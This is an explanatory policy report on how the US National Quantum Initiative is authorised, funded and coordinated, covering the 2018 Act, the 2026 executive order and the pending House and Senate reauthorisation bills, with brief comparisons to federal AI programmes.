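# National technology missions and their governance: the US National Quantum Initiative compared with AI programmes

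## What is a national technology mission, and how does Washington run one?

A national technology mission is a government programme that directs several agencies, and often companies, towards a stated technological goal. The best-known example is the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969. The United States now runs similar programmes in quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI). The National Quantum Initiative (NQI), which Congress set up by law in 2018, covers quantum research across the federal government. The main counterparts in AI are the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science that began with a presidential order in November 2025. Britain, the European Union, China and India also have quantum and AI programmes.

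The idea of a national technology mission dates back at least to 1987, when the economist Henry Ergas wrote of policies aimed at "radical innovations needed to achieve clearly set out goals of national importance". *Missions for Governance* (2022), by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, quotes this definition and distinguishes its narrow, technological sense from a broader one that centres on public value. The European Union's plan for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030 is a mission in the broad sense. The quantum and AI programmes are closer to Ergas's definition.

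One stricter definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires a coordinated package of research and regulatory measures with well-defined objectives and a time frame. A national strategy, high-level committee or large research programme does not qualify by itself. The American programmes are borderline on this test. The 2018 quantum law, for example, aims at continued US leadership in the field, a goal with no end point. But governments use the word "mission" loosely. In *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*, the OECD notes that no official "mission label" exists and that critics now talk of "mission-washing", meaning the use of the term for policies with little of the substance.

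Most government action on technology takes simpler forms than a mission. With an ordinary research grant, one agency picks a proposal and pays for it, as the National Science Foundation did in 2024 when it announced $20 million for a facility to develop two types of quantum hardware. Regulation sets the terms on which others may act. A drug company, for example, must show the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An industrial subsidy pays firms to produce more, or to produce somewhere else, as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 does for companies that build semiconductor plants in the United States. A mission can use all of these tools, but somebody coordinates them around one agenda. This is hard to do, and according to the OECD chapter *Enlisting actors, programmes and budgets from science, technology and innovation and beyond*, many experts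 think most missions stay focused on technology and never bring in the regulators.

### Quantum technology and AI as objects of policy

Quantum information science covers quantum sensing, quantum networking and quantum computing. Quantum sensors use the sensitivity of atoms and similar systems to measure things like time, gravity or magnetic fields very precisely. Quantum networks carry quantum states between devices, usually as particles of light. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. This makes them far faster for certain problems. A physical qubit, such as a single trapped ion or a superconducting circuit, is fragile, and errors accumulate over a long calculation. Error correction makes a group of physical qubits work as a single, more reliable logical qubit by detecting and correcting errors as they occur. A fault-tolerant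 quantum computer does this well enough to run long calculations.

Present machines are far from that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Quantum Computing* (2026) that many experimental machines have about 100 qubits or fewer. Simulating the chemical reactions that matter for fertilisers and medicines will probably take more than 100,000, and breaking certain kinds of encryption may take more than 1 million. Estimates range from 300 physical qubits per logical qubit to 10,000 or more, so a million-qubit machine might provide anywhere from 100 to about 3,000 logical qubits. These requirements may fall as qubits improve. The Department of Energy's 2024 roadmap aims for 10,000 physical qubits in ten years. There is also no agreement on the best way to build a qubit. GAO describes seven approaches, which need different equipment.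 Superconducting qubits need refrigerators that reach almost absolute zero, while trapped ions need specialised lasers, so a government that builds a facility is to some extent betting on a design.

Companies already sell AI to a very large public, and private investors finance most of the leading systems. Some quantum computing companies rent out time on prototypes over the internet, but federal officials told GAO that the direct economic advantage of developing a quantum computer is still unclear. Public funding may therefore help determine whether a useful quantum computer is ever built. A public AI programme instead has to find work that the market leaves undone, such as giving university researchers computing power or developing ways to measure how well systems perform. The government also has less leverage over AI companies through research funding, because most of them can carry on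 without it.

### Authorisations, appropriations and executive orders

In Washington, one law usually creates a programme and another funds it. An authorisation sets up the programme or permits spending on it, often up to a stated ceiling, but supplies no money. An appropriation supplies the money, usually for one year. The Constitution does not require this split, as Saturno explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023). The House made the split a formal rule in 1837, after arguments over policy had held up spending bills, and the Senate followed in 1850.

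The split between authorisation and appropriation causes much confusion about how much money a new programme will get. Congress may appropriate less than the authorised amount, or nothing, even where the authorising law specifies "not less than" a certain sum. Congress can also keep funding a programme whose authorisation has expired, because only each chamber's own rules require prior authorisation, and the appropriation then serves as its own legal authority. The NQI has needed such funding because the 2018 law authorised money only through 2023. An expired authorisation does expose the money to a procedural objection on the House floor, though the House can waive it.

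A president can start a mission without waiting for Congress by issuing an executive order, a written instruction to agencies that rests on the Constitution or on powers Congress has delegated. The order cannot draw money beyond what Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Saturno adds that, under House rules, an order does not by itself count as an authorisation for future appropriations. Any later president can also revoke it. George H. W. Bush issued an order in 1992 on what federal contractors must tell employees about joining unions. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. A mission that begins with an executive order can start quickly, but it must rely on money and powers that agencies already have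 until Congress adds more.

### Who coordinates

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is supposed to coordinate multi-agency programmes. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the previous science advisory structure. The office is small. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), gives its fiscal 2023 appropriation as $7.96 million, and much of its staff is on loan from other agencies. OSTP works largely through the National Science and Technology Council, a nominally cabinet-level body whose meetings the president and cabinet members rarely attend. Subcommittees of lower-ranking officials do the actual work. The one for quantum technology is the Subcommittee on Quantum Information Science (SCQIS), which OSTP chairs jointly with three agencies.

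None of these bodies controls the research money. Each agency pays for research out of its own budget, and the council has no appropriation. Agencies contribute to its running costs, including the small coordination offices that support some programmes, under an arrangement known informally as "pass the hat". In fiscal 2020 the office for computing research received $4.4 million this way. OSTP has some influence over the budget. Each year it writes a memorandum of research priorities with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget request, and it advises OMB on agencies' proposals. But it does not review those proposals before they reach OMB, and the president, OMB's director and the cabinet make the final decisions. Some experts cited in an older Congressional Research Service report think the council has too little authority over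 the agencies it coordinates.

The coordinators can compile a budget crosscut, a table that adds up what different agencies spend on one subject. Congress often requires one every year. The crosscut shows whether funding for a field is growing and which agency provides most of it. It does not allocate money, and most of a large total may be for work that the agencies would have done anyway.

### An inherited form

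Congress has used this arrangement before. The U.S. Congress' *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991* set out "to help ensure the continued leadership of the United States" in advanced computing. It put OSTP's director in charge of coordination and an annual report, called for an advisory committee of outsiders, and required every participating agency to tell OMB which parts of its budget request belonged to the programme. It also gave the agencies separate tasks and spending ceilings. The ceiling for the National Science Foundation rose from $213 million in fiscal 1992 to $413 million in fiscal 1996. The four agencies that matter most for quantum technology and AI were already there, and their roles have changed little since:

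| Agency | What it does | Task under the 1991 Act | Recent quantum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy (DOE) | Funds physical science and oversees national laboratories with large shared facilities | Computing research for energy; consortia of laboratories, companies and universities | Joint use of quantum and ordinary computers to simulate chemical reactions |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Funds research and training, mostly at universities | Computing and network support for all of science and engineering | $20 million for a quantum fabrication facility |
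| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops measurement methods and standards, within the Department of Commerce | Benchmark tests and standards that let systems work together | Low-noise amplifiers and cooling equipment for superconducting qubits |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Pays outside teams to attempt high-risk research for the military | Fibre optics, switches and protocols for a national research network | Checks on whether any type of quantum computer can be worth more than it costs by 2033 |

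The 1991 Act also set a measurable target, which was for parts of the research network to carry a gigabit of data per second by 1996, as far as was technically feasible. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which covered research on matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, kept the 1991 Act's general form but left the programme to set its own goals and metrics. It also required a strategic plan, updated every three years, and an outside review by the National Research Council at the same interval.

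The White House had already organised both the nanotechnology and quantum initiatives when Congress gave them a legal basis. Congress acted on nanotechnology in 2003, but the initiative's subcommittee dated from August 2000 and its coordination office from January 2001, according to the National Academies. In quantum policy, SCQIS began work in June 2018 and the NQI Act followed that December. Much of such an initiative is separate work under a common name, and the nanotechnology initiative's own website, *About the NNI*, described it as the "individual and cooperative" activities of 25 agencies.

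The quantum law seems to copy wording from older technology laws. The 1991, 2003 and 2018 Acts all call for an annual "analysis of the progress made toward achieving the goals and priorities" of the programme. The nanotechnology and quantum Acts both call for a coordinated budget proposal that ensures a "balanced" research portfolio and "an appropriate level of research effort", with only the name of the technology changed. The spending ceilings in these laws tend to expire long before the programmes do. Those for nanotechnology ended with fiscal 2008, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, while many of the Act's other provisions have no end date.

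### One hundred million dollars, from bill to laboratory

Suppose Congress passes a bill, and the president signs it, authorising $100 million for the first year of a shared test site for error-corrected quantum computers, with ceilings of $60 million for DOE, $25 million for NSF and $15 million for NIST. The programme has a name and a purpose but does not yet have any money.

Next, the agencies write their budget requests. The priorities memorandum from OSTP and OMB may well mention quantum computing, but DOE has other things to build and might ask for only $40 million. OSTP can argue for more once the request is at OMB, but it may not succeed. The president's budget is due in Congress in early February.

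Congress divides regular appropriations among twelve bills. DOE's share of the test site belongs in the energy and water bill, and the NSF and NIST shares belong in the commerce, justice and science bill. If DARPA took part, its share would belong in the defence bill. A different subcommittee writes each bill, and no subcommittee has to match another's decision. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate on any of these bills unless 60 senators vote to end it.

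The fiscal year starts on 1 October, but Congress usually passes its regular appropriations bills late. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) lists only four years since fiscal 1977 for which Congress enacted them all on time, the last of them fiscal 1997. When it is late, Congress normally passes a continuing resolution, which extends funding at roughly the previous year's rate and typically forbids agencies to start anything new. This does little harm to an established programme, but the test site has to wait unless Congress writes in an exception. If Congress fails to pass even a continuing resolution, the affected agencies have to stop most of their work.

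If the full-year bills pass in March with $40 million for DOE, $20 million for NSF and nothing for NIST, the test site would have 60% of its authorised money but no funds for the agency meant to develop its measurement methods. NIST would still have a legal duty to take part, but it could not transfer money from another appropriation unless a law allowed it. The DOE sum may not appear in the text of the law, because Congress often appropriates a lump sum for a whole account and explains the details in a committee report. Such reports do not usually bind agencies, though agencies tend to follow them.

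DOE and NSF must then invite proposals, judge them and sign agreements. If the appropriation lasts a single year, they have until 30 September, about six months, to commit the money. The Treasury pays later, as the laboratory hires people and buys equipment, so spending can lag far behind the appropriation. An administration that dislikes the project generally cannot refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated, but it can leave the test site out of its next request. By the time the laboratory has its first staff, the same subcommittees are already considering the second year's money.

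## What did the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 set up?

The U.S. Congress' *National Quantum Initiative Act* (2018), which President Trump signed on 21 December 2018, has four parts. The first creates a programme and the bodies that coordinate it, and the other three give research duties to NIST, NSF and DOE. The Department of Defense has a seat on the main coordinating body but no part of its own, and a separate defence law covers some of its quantum work. A Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), would include that work in the initiative's planning.

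### The ten-year plan

The Act calls on agencies to keep the United States in the lead in quantum information science by training more people, filling gaps in basic knowledge, developing shared facilities and promoting international standards. It also calls on them to plan together and to work with companies and universities. It sets no technical target. It does not require a working quantum computer by any date or favour any type of qubit.

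Congress left the targets to the executive branch. The president must establish "the goals, priorities, and metrics for a 10-year plan" to speed up the development of quantum applications, and can choose which agencies and committees to act through. The Act later tells SCQIS to set goals and priorities but doesn't mention metrics there, so no particular body has a clear duty to decide how to measure the plan's success.

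### SCQIS and the Coordination Office

The Act set out the duties of SCQIS and required it to include representatives of NIST, NSF, DOE, NASA, the Department of Defense, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and OSTP. The president can add other agencies. The Act makes the heads of NIST, NSF and DOE joint chairs. In practice, OSTP is a fourth co-chair, and GAO describes OSTP's role in the initiative as central.

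Besides setting goals, SCQIS coordinates the agencies' research and education programmes. It also assesses the quantum workforce, the need for federal facilities and the progress of other countries. The Act required it to produce two five-year strategic plans, the first by December 2019 and the second by December 2024, but an overall plan was still unfinished in August 2025. The chairs must send each plan to the president, the advisory committee and Congress. They must also give Congress an annual budget report at the same time as the president's budget request.

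SCQIS has little power to make any of this happen. It can propose a joint budget for the whole initiative, but OMB does not have to accept it, and the Act does not let SCQIS overrule an agency that ignores its priorities. The Act does require NSF's quantum centres to support the goals that SCQIS sets, but DOE sets the goals for its own quantum research.

The National Quantum Coordination Office, which sits within OSTP, does the daily work. OSTP's director appoints its head after consulting the secretaries of commerce and energy and the director of NSF. The staff are on loan from the agencies on SCQIS. The Act also requires those agencies to pay the office's costs, as OSTP's director determines.

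The office supports the committees, acts as a point of contact on civilian quantum work and promotes access to existing quantum computers for outside researchers. It is also supposed to encourage agencies to invite and select research proposals jointly. If NSF and DOE were both about to fund similar work on quantum networks, for example, the office could suggest a single competition, but either agency could decline. The Act does not give the office research grants to award, so universities must still apply to agencies for funding.

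### The advisory committee

The third body, the National Quantum Initiative Advisory Committee, is meant to provide an outside view. The president must appoint its members from industry, universities and federal laboratories. They must independently assess whether the programme is making progress, whether it is well managed and whether it needs revising, and report to the president and Congress at least every two years. The committee can only recommend changes, and the Act does not require anyone to respond.

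The advisory committee's first report was due within 180 days of the Act, in June 2019, but President Trump did not establish the committee until that August. The White House's *Executive Order on Establishing the National Quantum Initiative Advisory Committee* allowed for up to 22 appointed members and let the secretary of energy, rather than the president, choose them.

President Biden replaced this order in May 2022. The new order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, raised the limit to 26 members and returned the appointments to the president. OMB's director wrote in *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Executive Order* (Young, 2022) that it created a "direct line" between the president and the committee and would not affect federal spending over five years. The move to the White House was partly a change of status, because OSTP's director or a deputy had been a co-chair since 2019 and the secretary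 of energy kept some administrative functions after 2022.

New members joined the committee in December 2022, and it published its first independent assessment in June 2023, almost four years after the original deadline. A second report, on quantum networking, followed in September 2024.

The committee is also less independent than the Act's wording suggests. Gretchen Campbell, the government's co-chair for the members who joined in 2022, also directed the Coordination Office, so one of the two people leading the assessment was running part of what it covered. Another member, Mark Ritter of IBM, was on the steering committee of a DOE quantum centre. Such overlaps are probably hard to avoid in a small field where the government funds much of the research, and they bring in people who know the programme well. But such a committee seems better placed to suggest improvements than to recommend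 closing a centre.

### What each agency does

The Act directs NIST to expand its research on measurement and standards. For example, NIST's low-noise amplifiers can help a quantum system last longer. Many companies can use research like this, so each has less reason to pay for it alone.

The Act also required NIST to convene a consortium within a year to identify the measurements, standards and cybersecurity a quantum industry would need. This became the Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), an industry-led group of businesses, research institutions and government agencies. The consortium was also to find gaps in existing research and recommend how NIST and the wider programme could fill them. QED-C and its parent organisation have since reported on supply chains and public-private partnerships, according to GAO. The Act gives the consortium an advisory role, with no power to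 regulate companies or direct NIST's budget.

Under the Act, NSF awards competitive grants for basic research and education and sets up two to five centres that bring together fields such as physics, computer science and chemistry. Each centre runs for five years and can then compete for another five, though NSF can close an underperforming centre early. Applicants must explain how their centre would support itself once the grant ends, which seems a demanding requirement for basic research. In 2020, NSF and OSTP started a partnership that develops quantum teaching materials for schools.

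The Act also gave DOE a basic research programme and between two and five centres, on the same five-year terms. DOE set up five centres in 2020, each led by a national laboratory. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces $625 Million to Advance the Next Phase* (2025), DOE renewed all five in November 2025 for up to five years, after a peer-reviewed competition. Only $125 million of the $625 million came from fiscal 2025 money, and the rest depends on future appropriations. DOE said it could still cancel an award during negotiations.

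| DOE centre | Lead laboratory | Work planned under the 2025 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Co-design Center for Quantum Advantage | Brookhaven | Better materials for superconducting and diamond-based devices; modular designs |
| Superconducting Quantum Materials and Systems Center | Fermilab | Devices based on microwave cavities; refrigeration; links between processors |
| Q-NEXT | Argonne | Chip components and algorithms; links between laboratories and cities; sensors |
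| Quantum Systems Accelerator | Lawrence Berkeley | Error correction with neutral atoms, ions and superconducting circuits |
| Quantum Science Center | Oak Ridge | Open-source software for combining quantum and ordinary high-performance computers |

The Fermilab centre works on superconducting microwave cavities, which are hollow metal chambers. Their cold walls absorb very little energy, so microwaves can persist inside for a long time, and a quantum state stored in those microwaves can last longer. The chambers have to stay close to absolute zero, so a larger machine needs more cooling and eventually will not fit in one refrigerator. The centre is therefore developing new methods of refrigeration and ways to connect many quantum processors. Department of Energy officials describe this as groundwork for "quantum data centers", in which the linked processors would work together.

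This kind of work fits a national laboratory better than an ordinary university grant, since it needs large equipment and engineers who stay for years. DOE has spread the risk across several types of hardware, with its five centres together covering superconducting circuits, neutral atoms, ions and diamond. The drawback is that no single design gets all the money.

The government counts 14 national quantum centres. NSF and DOE could set up at most ten between them under these provisions, so at least four must have been set up under some other authority.

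### Changes in 2021 and 2022

SCQIS consists largely of agencies that do or fund research. Congress added a second body, the Subcommittee on the Economic and Security Implications of Quantum Information Science, in the defence act for fiscal 2022, which became law on 27 December 2021. Under the U.S. Code, the new subcommittee's members include the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Justice. None of these departments has a guaranteed seat on SCQIS, although NIST, which is part of Commerce, does.

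The new subcommittee tracks federal investment in quantum research and reviews the risk that foreign governments will exploit it. Like SCQIS, it mostly makes recommendations. For example, it can recommend an export control on a component to the secretaries of commerce and state, who decide whether to impose it. It must also work with SCQIS to balance scientific progress against the economic and security implications. The law does not say who decides when the two disagree, for instance over whether a university should share a result with foreign colleagues. Congress extended the duties of the Coordination Office and the advisory committee, which now serve both subcommittees.

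The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 made further changes. Several of them concern networks and encryption:

- NIST must carry out research to help standardise quantum networking, communications and sensing. It must do the same for quantum cryptography, which uses quantum physics to protect messages, and for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers.
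- DOE gained a research programme on quantum network infrastructure and another, called Quantum User Expansion for Science and Technology, to widen access to quantum machines.
- A working group within SCQIS had to send Congress a plan for quantum networking by 1 January 2026. The U.S. Code requires this plan to cover international standards, security and the position of the United States relative to other countries.

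The CHIPS and Science Act also provided for quantum education. But it did not update the clause that authorised NIST's quantum funding through fiscal 2023, so NIST took on its new duties with little more than a year of that authorisation left.

### What expired in 2023

The 2018 Act's funding clauses ran out on 30 September 2023, but news reports often say the Act itself ended then. Axios (2023) and FedScoop's *Lawmakers introduce bipartisan bill to reauthorize National Quantum Initiative Act* both wrote that the Act had "expired" on that date. Axios' *Senators to unveil bipartisan quantum bill* (2026) repeated the error, saying that Congress let the initiative expire in 2023. Before the deadline, *Public-Private Partnerships Will Be Key in National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization* (2023), from the think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), more accurately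 described the Act's funding, rather than the Act, as about to expire.

The Act authorises the programme, both subcommittees, the Coordination Office and the advisory committee for 11 years from its passage, until 21 December 2029. The president can continue their work beyond that date by determining that national economic or security needs require it. The research duties of NIST, NSF and DOE have no general expiry date in the Act. The executive branch still treats the law as in force. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, relied on both the 2018 Act and the 2022 order when it called for a new membership list for the advisory committee.

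Under the funding clauses that lapsed, NIST, NSF and DOE only had to allocate "up to" a certain sum each year, out of money Congress had already given them for their general work. An agency could comply while spending much less than the maximum. The clauses covered only NIST's quantum activities and the NSF and DOE centres. The Act never set a sum for the wider quantum research programmes at NSF and DOE, so those programmes had no funding clause that could lapse.

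In practice, the agencies could continue their quantum work after the lapse. From October 2023, NSF no longer had an instruction to allocate up to $10 million a year to each quantum centre it supported, but it could still pay for the work from its general research appropriation. DOE renewed its centres two years after the lapse. The renewal averages $25 million per centre per year if it runs for the full five years, which equals the maximum that the 2018 Act had set for 2019 to 2023. GAO likewise reports fairly steady federal spending on quantum computing since fiscal 2020.

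The lapse still weakens a quantum centre's claim to money against everything else in its agency's budget. The appropriations subcommittees can see from the sums in an authorisation what Congress once thought reasonable, and supporters can cite those sums when they ask for more. The House also allows a procedural objection to unauthorised spending, but this is probably a smaller danger here because the quantum money sits inside much larger accounts.

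The delay in passing a new authorisation has probably had a larger effect, because Congress tends to revise a programme's duties when it renews the funding. The Act still describes the main NSF and DOE programmes as basic research. By October 2023, as Axios reported, the leaders of the House science committee wanted to add early-stage applied research, which would bring the law closer to what quantum companies now need. Agencies already have some freedom to support such work, since the Act's general purposes include demonstration and application. But its specific instructions date from 2018, apart from additions in 2021 and 2022.

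The 2029 date may also not be final. The renewed DOE centres could run until about 2030, slightly longer than the current authority of the bodies that coordinate them. A president could extend those bodies without a new law. The White House set up SCQIS before the Act existed, so a later administration could presumably set up a similar body.

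## What would the 2026 executive order and reauthorisation bills change?

The US government is trying to update the NQI through an executive order and new legislation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14413 on 22 June 2026 (the White House first posted it as number 14411), and agencies should already be carrying it out. In April 2026, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to renew and expand the 2018 Act, but neither has become law. The order and the bills broadly aim to add manufacturing, components and practical uses to an initiative that began with basic research.

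### Inside the executive order

The order's broadest task is to update the National Quantum Strategy with new policies on commercialisation, component suppliers and partnerships with companies. The president's assistant for science and technology, who is usually also the director of OSTP, is responsible for the update. SCQIS writes the initiative's strategic plans under the 2018 Act, but has only a consulting role in this update. It is unclear whether the new strategy will also count as the five-year plan that SCQIS owed Congress by December 2024. Once the strategy comes out, agencies have 30 days to tell the science adviser and OMB how they have changed their programmes to fit it. OMB can then compare their responses with their budget requests.

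The order's firmest technical target is to put next-generation quantum sensors into use by 30 September 2028. It gave the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, 60 days to pick at least three projects for this purpose. The 2018 Act contains nothing so specific. But the order sets no performance standard, so the department could meet the date by choosing sensors that are nearly ready. Commerce, DOE, NSF and NASA must also write five-year plans for quantum sensing and networking, with NASA's covering civilian uses in space.

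The order calls for a quantum computer at a DOE facility, but the text that the White House published gives no delivery date for it. PYMNTS's *White House Looks to Speed Up Transition to Quantum Computing* (2026) reported a 2028 goal for this "scientifically relevant quantum computer", but that date applies to a different machine. Trump signed a separate order, number 14412, on encryption the same day, which gives defence agencies five years to comply, as Williams reported in *Unraveling the Pentagon’s quantum problem* (2026).

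The commerce secretary must analyse the supply chain for quantum components and plan how to strengthen the industry. Four agencies must plan how to get more components made in the United States. They may use prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set specification. Their plan must also identify any laws or regulations that need changing, so the White House seems to expect to need Congress for part of this. The Department of Defense must also open the chip foundries it sponsors to more domestic users.

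There is no agreed way to count quantum jobs, so the workforce provisions require the Department of Labor and NSF to define which occupations are relevant and work out how to track them. The government's personnel office must write a recruitment strategy, which may include special pay rates. NSF must begin a network of National QIST (quantum information science and technology) Workforce Development Institutes to improve training and coordinate it across federal, state and local agencies.

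The order also calls for the "reconstitution" of the advisory committee, which suggests the committee had stopped working. The science adviser has until January 2027 to recommend a new membership list and must ask the committee for advice on component technologies. But the order sets no deadline for the president to appoint anyone.

Much of the order's wording is loose. DOE must "explore" partnership models, and NSF must "take steps" to issue grants for shared facilities. An agency could satisfy either instruction without building anything. Most of the resulting plans and reports go to the White House, and the order requires agencies to publish very little, so outsiders cannot easily tell which deadlines the agencies have met. The main ones are:

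| Due | Task | Responsible | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2026 | Choose at least three sensor projects | Defence secretary | Date passed; outcome unclear |
| 21 August 2026 | Propose staffing for a larger quantum counterintelligence team | FBI director | Date passed; outcome unclear |
| 20 September 2026 | Identify specifications for the quantum computer | Energy secretary | Date passed; outcome unclear |
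| 20 September 2026 | Report on the supply-chain plan | Commerce secretary | Date passed; outcome unclear |
| 20 September 2026 | Write a federal recruitment strategy | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Date passed; outcome unclear |
| 20 October 2026 | Report on five-year sensing and networking plans | Commerce, DOE, NSF and NASA | Date passed; outcome unclear |
| 20 October 2026 | Plan for domestic components | Defense, Commerce, DOE and NSF | Date passed; outcome unclear |
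| 20 October 2026 | Find a way to track quantum jobs | Labor and NSF | Date passed; outcome unclear |
| 20 October 2026 | Recommend how to align international agreements with the order | Secretary of state | Date passed; outcome unclear |
| 19 December 2026 | Update the National Quantum Strategy | President's science adviser | Not yet due; no sign of publication |
| 19 December 2026 | Set up a centre to assess the performance of quantum computers | Energy secretary | Not yet due |
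| 19 December 2026 | Widen access to defence-sponsored foundries | Defence secretary | Not yet due |
| 19 December 2026 | Begin the workforce institutes and grants for shared facilities | NSF director | Not yet due |
| 18 January 2027 | Recommend new advisory committee members | President's science adviser | Not yet due |
| 22 June 2027, then yearly | Report on the security implications of commercial quantum computers | Director of national intelligence and defence secretary | Not yet due |
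| 30 September 2028 | Put the chosen sensors into use | Defence secretary | Not yet due |

By late July, the Naval Research Laboratory was expanding its work on quantum sensing, computing and networking in response to the order, as Bennet reported in *Naval Research Laboratory Expands Quantum Program in Line With Executive Order 14413* (2026). This expansion does not show whether the defence secretary chose three sensor projects on time.

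### The Senate and House bills

Ten senators, five from each party, introduced the Senate bill, S. 3597, on 8 January 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 14 April. Randy Weber of Texas and two fellow Republicans introduced the House bill, H.R. 8462, the *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act* (2026), on 23 April. Six days later, the House Science Committee approved it by voice vote with twelve amendments.

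The bills agree on a good deal. Both would double the maximum number of NSF quantum centres to ten, give NIST up to three centres of its own and create a hub to coordinate quantum training. Both would also add the Departments of State, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services to SCQIS. Quantum Computing Report's *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization* sets out many of the differences:

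| Provision | Senate bill (S. 3597) | House bill (H.R. 8462) |
|---|---|---|
| End date for the programme and its coordinating bodies | 30 December 2034 | 30 December 2032 |
| New NIST centres | One to three, for sensing, manufacturing and networking | One to three "acceleration centers", which also prioritise quantum engineering |
| NSF test sites for applications | No limit on number | At most five |
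| Universities eligible for NSF awards to build research capacity | Those outside the top 70 for federal research spending | Those outside the top 100 |
| NASA | A research strategy and optional "initiatives" | A NASA Quantum Institute |
| DOE | No section of its own in the introduced bill | Ten-year computing plan; instrument and foundry programme; work on the electricity grid |
| Prize competitions | Agencies on SCQIS may hold them | No specific provision |
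| National Nanotechnology Program | Ends 180 days after enactment | Continues |

The House and Senate bills differ most on DOE. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the House bill would extend the department's quantum programme from basic research to development and demonstration, and require the ten-year computing plan within a year. Quantum Computing Report says the Senate bill would renew DOE's existing quantum research and centres, but the text introduced in the U.S. Congress does not renew them and mentions the centres mainly as bodies that others should coordinate with.

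The reason is probably committee jurisdiction. The House science committee handles civilian energy research as well as NSF and NIST, while in the Senate energy research belongs to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Senators have therefore proposed separate bills for DOE's quantum work, such as Dick Durbin and Steve Daines's Department of Energy Quantum Leadership Act of 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). It lapsed at the end of that Congress, but both men sponsor the current Senate bill. Any final law would need a decision about DOE, whose five centres cost more than NSF's.

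The two-year difference between the proposed end dates should be easier to settle. Either date would cover the full term of the renewed DOE centres, but the current 2029 date may not.

The two bills also differ on basic research. Both would add engineering and applications to the Act's purposes, but the House bill would remove the word "basic" from the goal of filling research gaps and "fundamental" from the description of what the programme invests in. Basic research would remain eligible for support, and the House committee adopted an amendment recognising its importance at the NSF centres. But the deletions would make it easier for an agency to move money towards products.

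The Senate bill goes further on oversight. SCQIS would have to include measures of each agency's impact in its annual budget report, which would fill a gap in the 2018 Act. The advisory committee would have to evaluate the programme every year and recommend activities to merge or end. But it would have to conduct the evaluation "in coordination with" SCQIS, whose agencies run much of the programme.

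The Senate bill would end the nanotechnology programme. This might affect the executive order, which relies on an NSF infrastructure programme that covers both quantum technology and nanotechnology. However, the bill requires OSTP to plan the closure so that it protects researchers' access to equipment.

### How much the bills would authorise

The Senate bill, as introduced, would set these annual ceilings for fiscal 2026 to 2030:

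| Activity | Annual ceiling | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| NIST research and industry consortium | $85 million | In 2026 and 2027, sums that the CHIPS and Science Act already authorised |
| NIST centres | $18 million each, or $54 million for three | NIST's existing appropriation |
| NSF centres | $10 million each, or $100 million for ten | NSF's existing appropriation |
| NASA quantum work | $25 million | NASA's existing appropriation |

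These ceilings total $264 million a year, but most of this would not be new money. Only the $85 million for NIST is a conventional authorisation of appropriations, while the other amounts use the 2018 Act's "up to" formula. The first year covered, fiscal 2026, ended on 30 September. The bill would also create training awards and test sites, but without separate funding amounts.

The Senate committee's summary of the bill gives $18 million a year for up to three NIST centres, which could be read as the total, but the bill's text allows up to $18 million for each centre. Over five years, the difference could be as much as $180 million.

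House members said uncertainty about fiscal 2026 funding made it hard to decide how much the initiative should get, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Quantum Policy Bill Advances to Full House Consideration*.

### The seven Senate amendments

The Senate committee replaced the introduced text with a substitute, according to the U.S. Congress record, so some of the details above may have changed. It also adopted seven amendments, which Nextgov/FCW's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026) describes:

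- Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, added three of her own bills. One would improve coordination between DOE and NSF and set up a quantum manufacturing institute. Another would create a public-private partnership for uses that are possible soon. The third would have OSTP coordinate a national strategy for moving to post-quantum cryptography.
- Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, added two amendments. One supports test sites where companies can build prototypes and scale them up, and the other clarifies NSF's programme for widening access to research equipment.
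- John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, would have the NSF centres consult the regional technology hubs that the Department of Commerce supports.
- Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, would extend the centres' research to neighbouring fields such as materials science. The centres would also use existing data centres and communication networks for demonstrations.

The House committee adopted an amendment from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that closely matches Blackburn's first two ideas. It covers coordination between DOE and NSF and a partnership for near-term applications, so the chambers are unlikely to disagree on either point. The partnership also has commercial support. D-Wave, a quantum computing company that could benefit from it, welcomed the Senate committee's vote.

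### Limits on foreign partners

Both bills encourage research with allies and would require OSTP to write an international cooperation strategy within a year. The Senate bill would also bar NIST and NSF from spending their international research money on quantum projects with a "foreign country of concern". The term covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the commerce secretary could add others after consulting the secretaries of defence and state and the director of national intelligence. The money also could not go to a university that has an agreement with a Confucius Institute, a cultural centre funded by the Chinese government.

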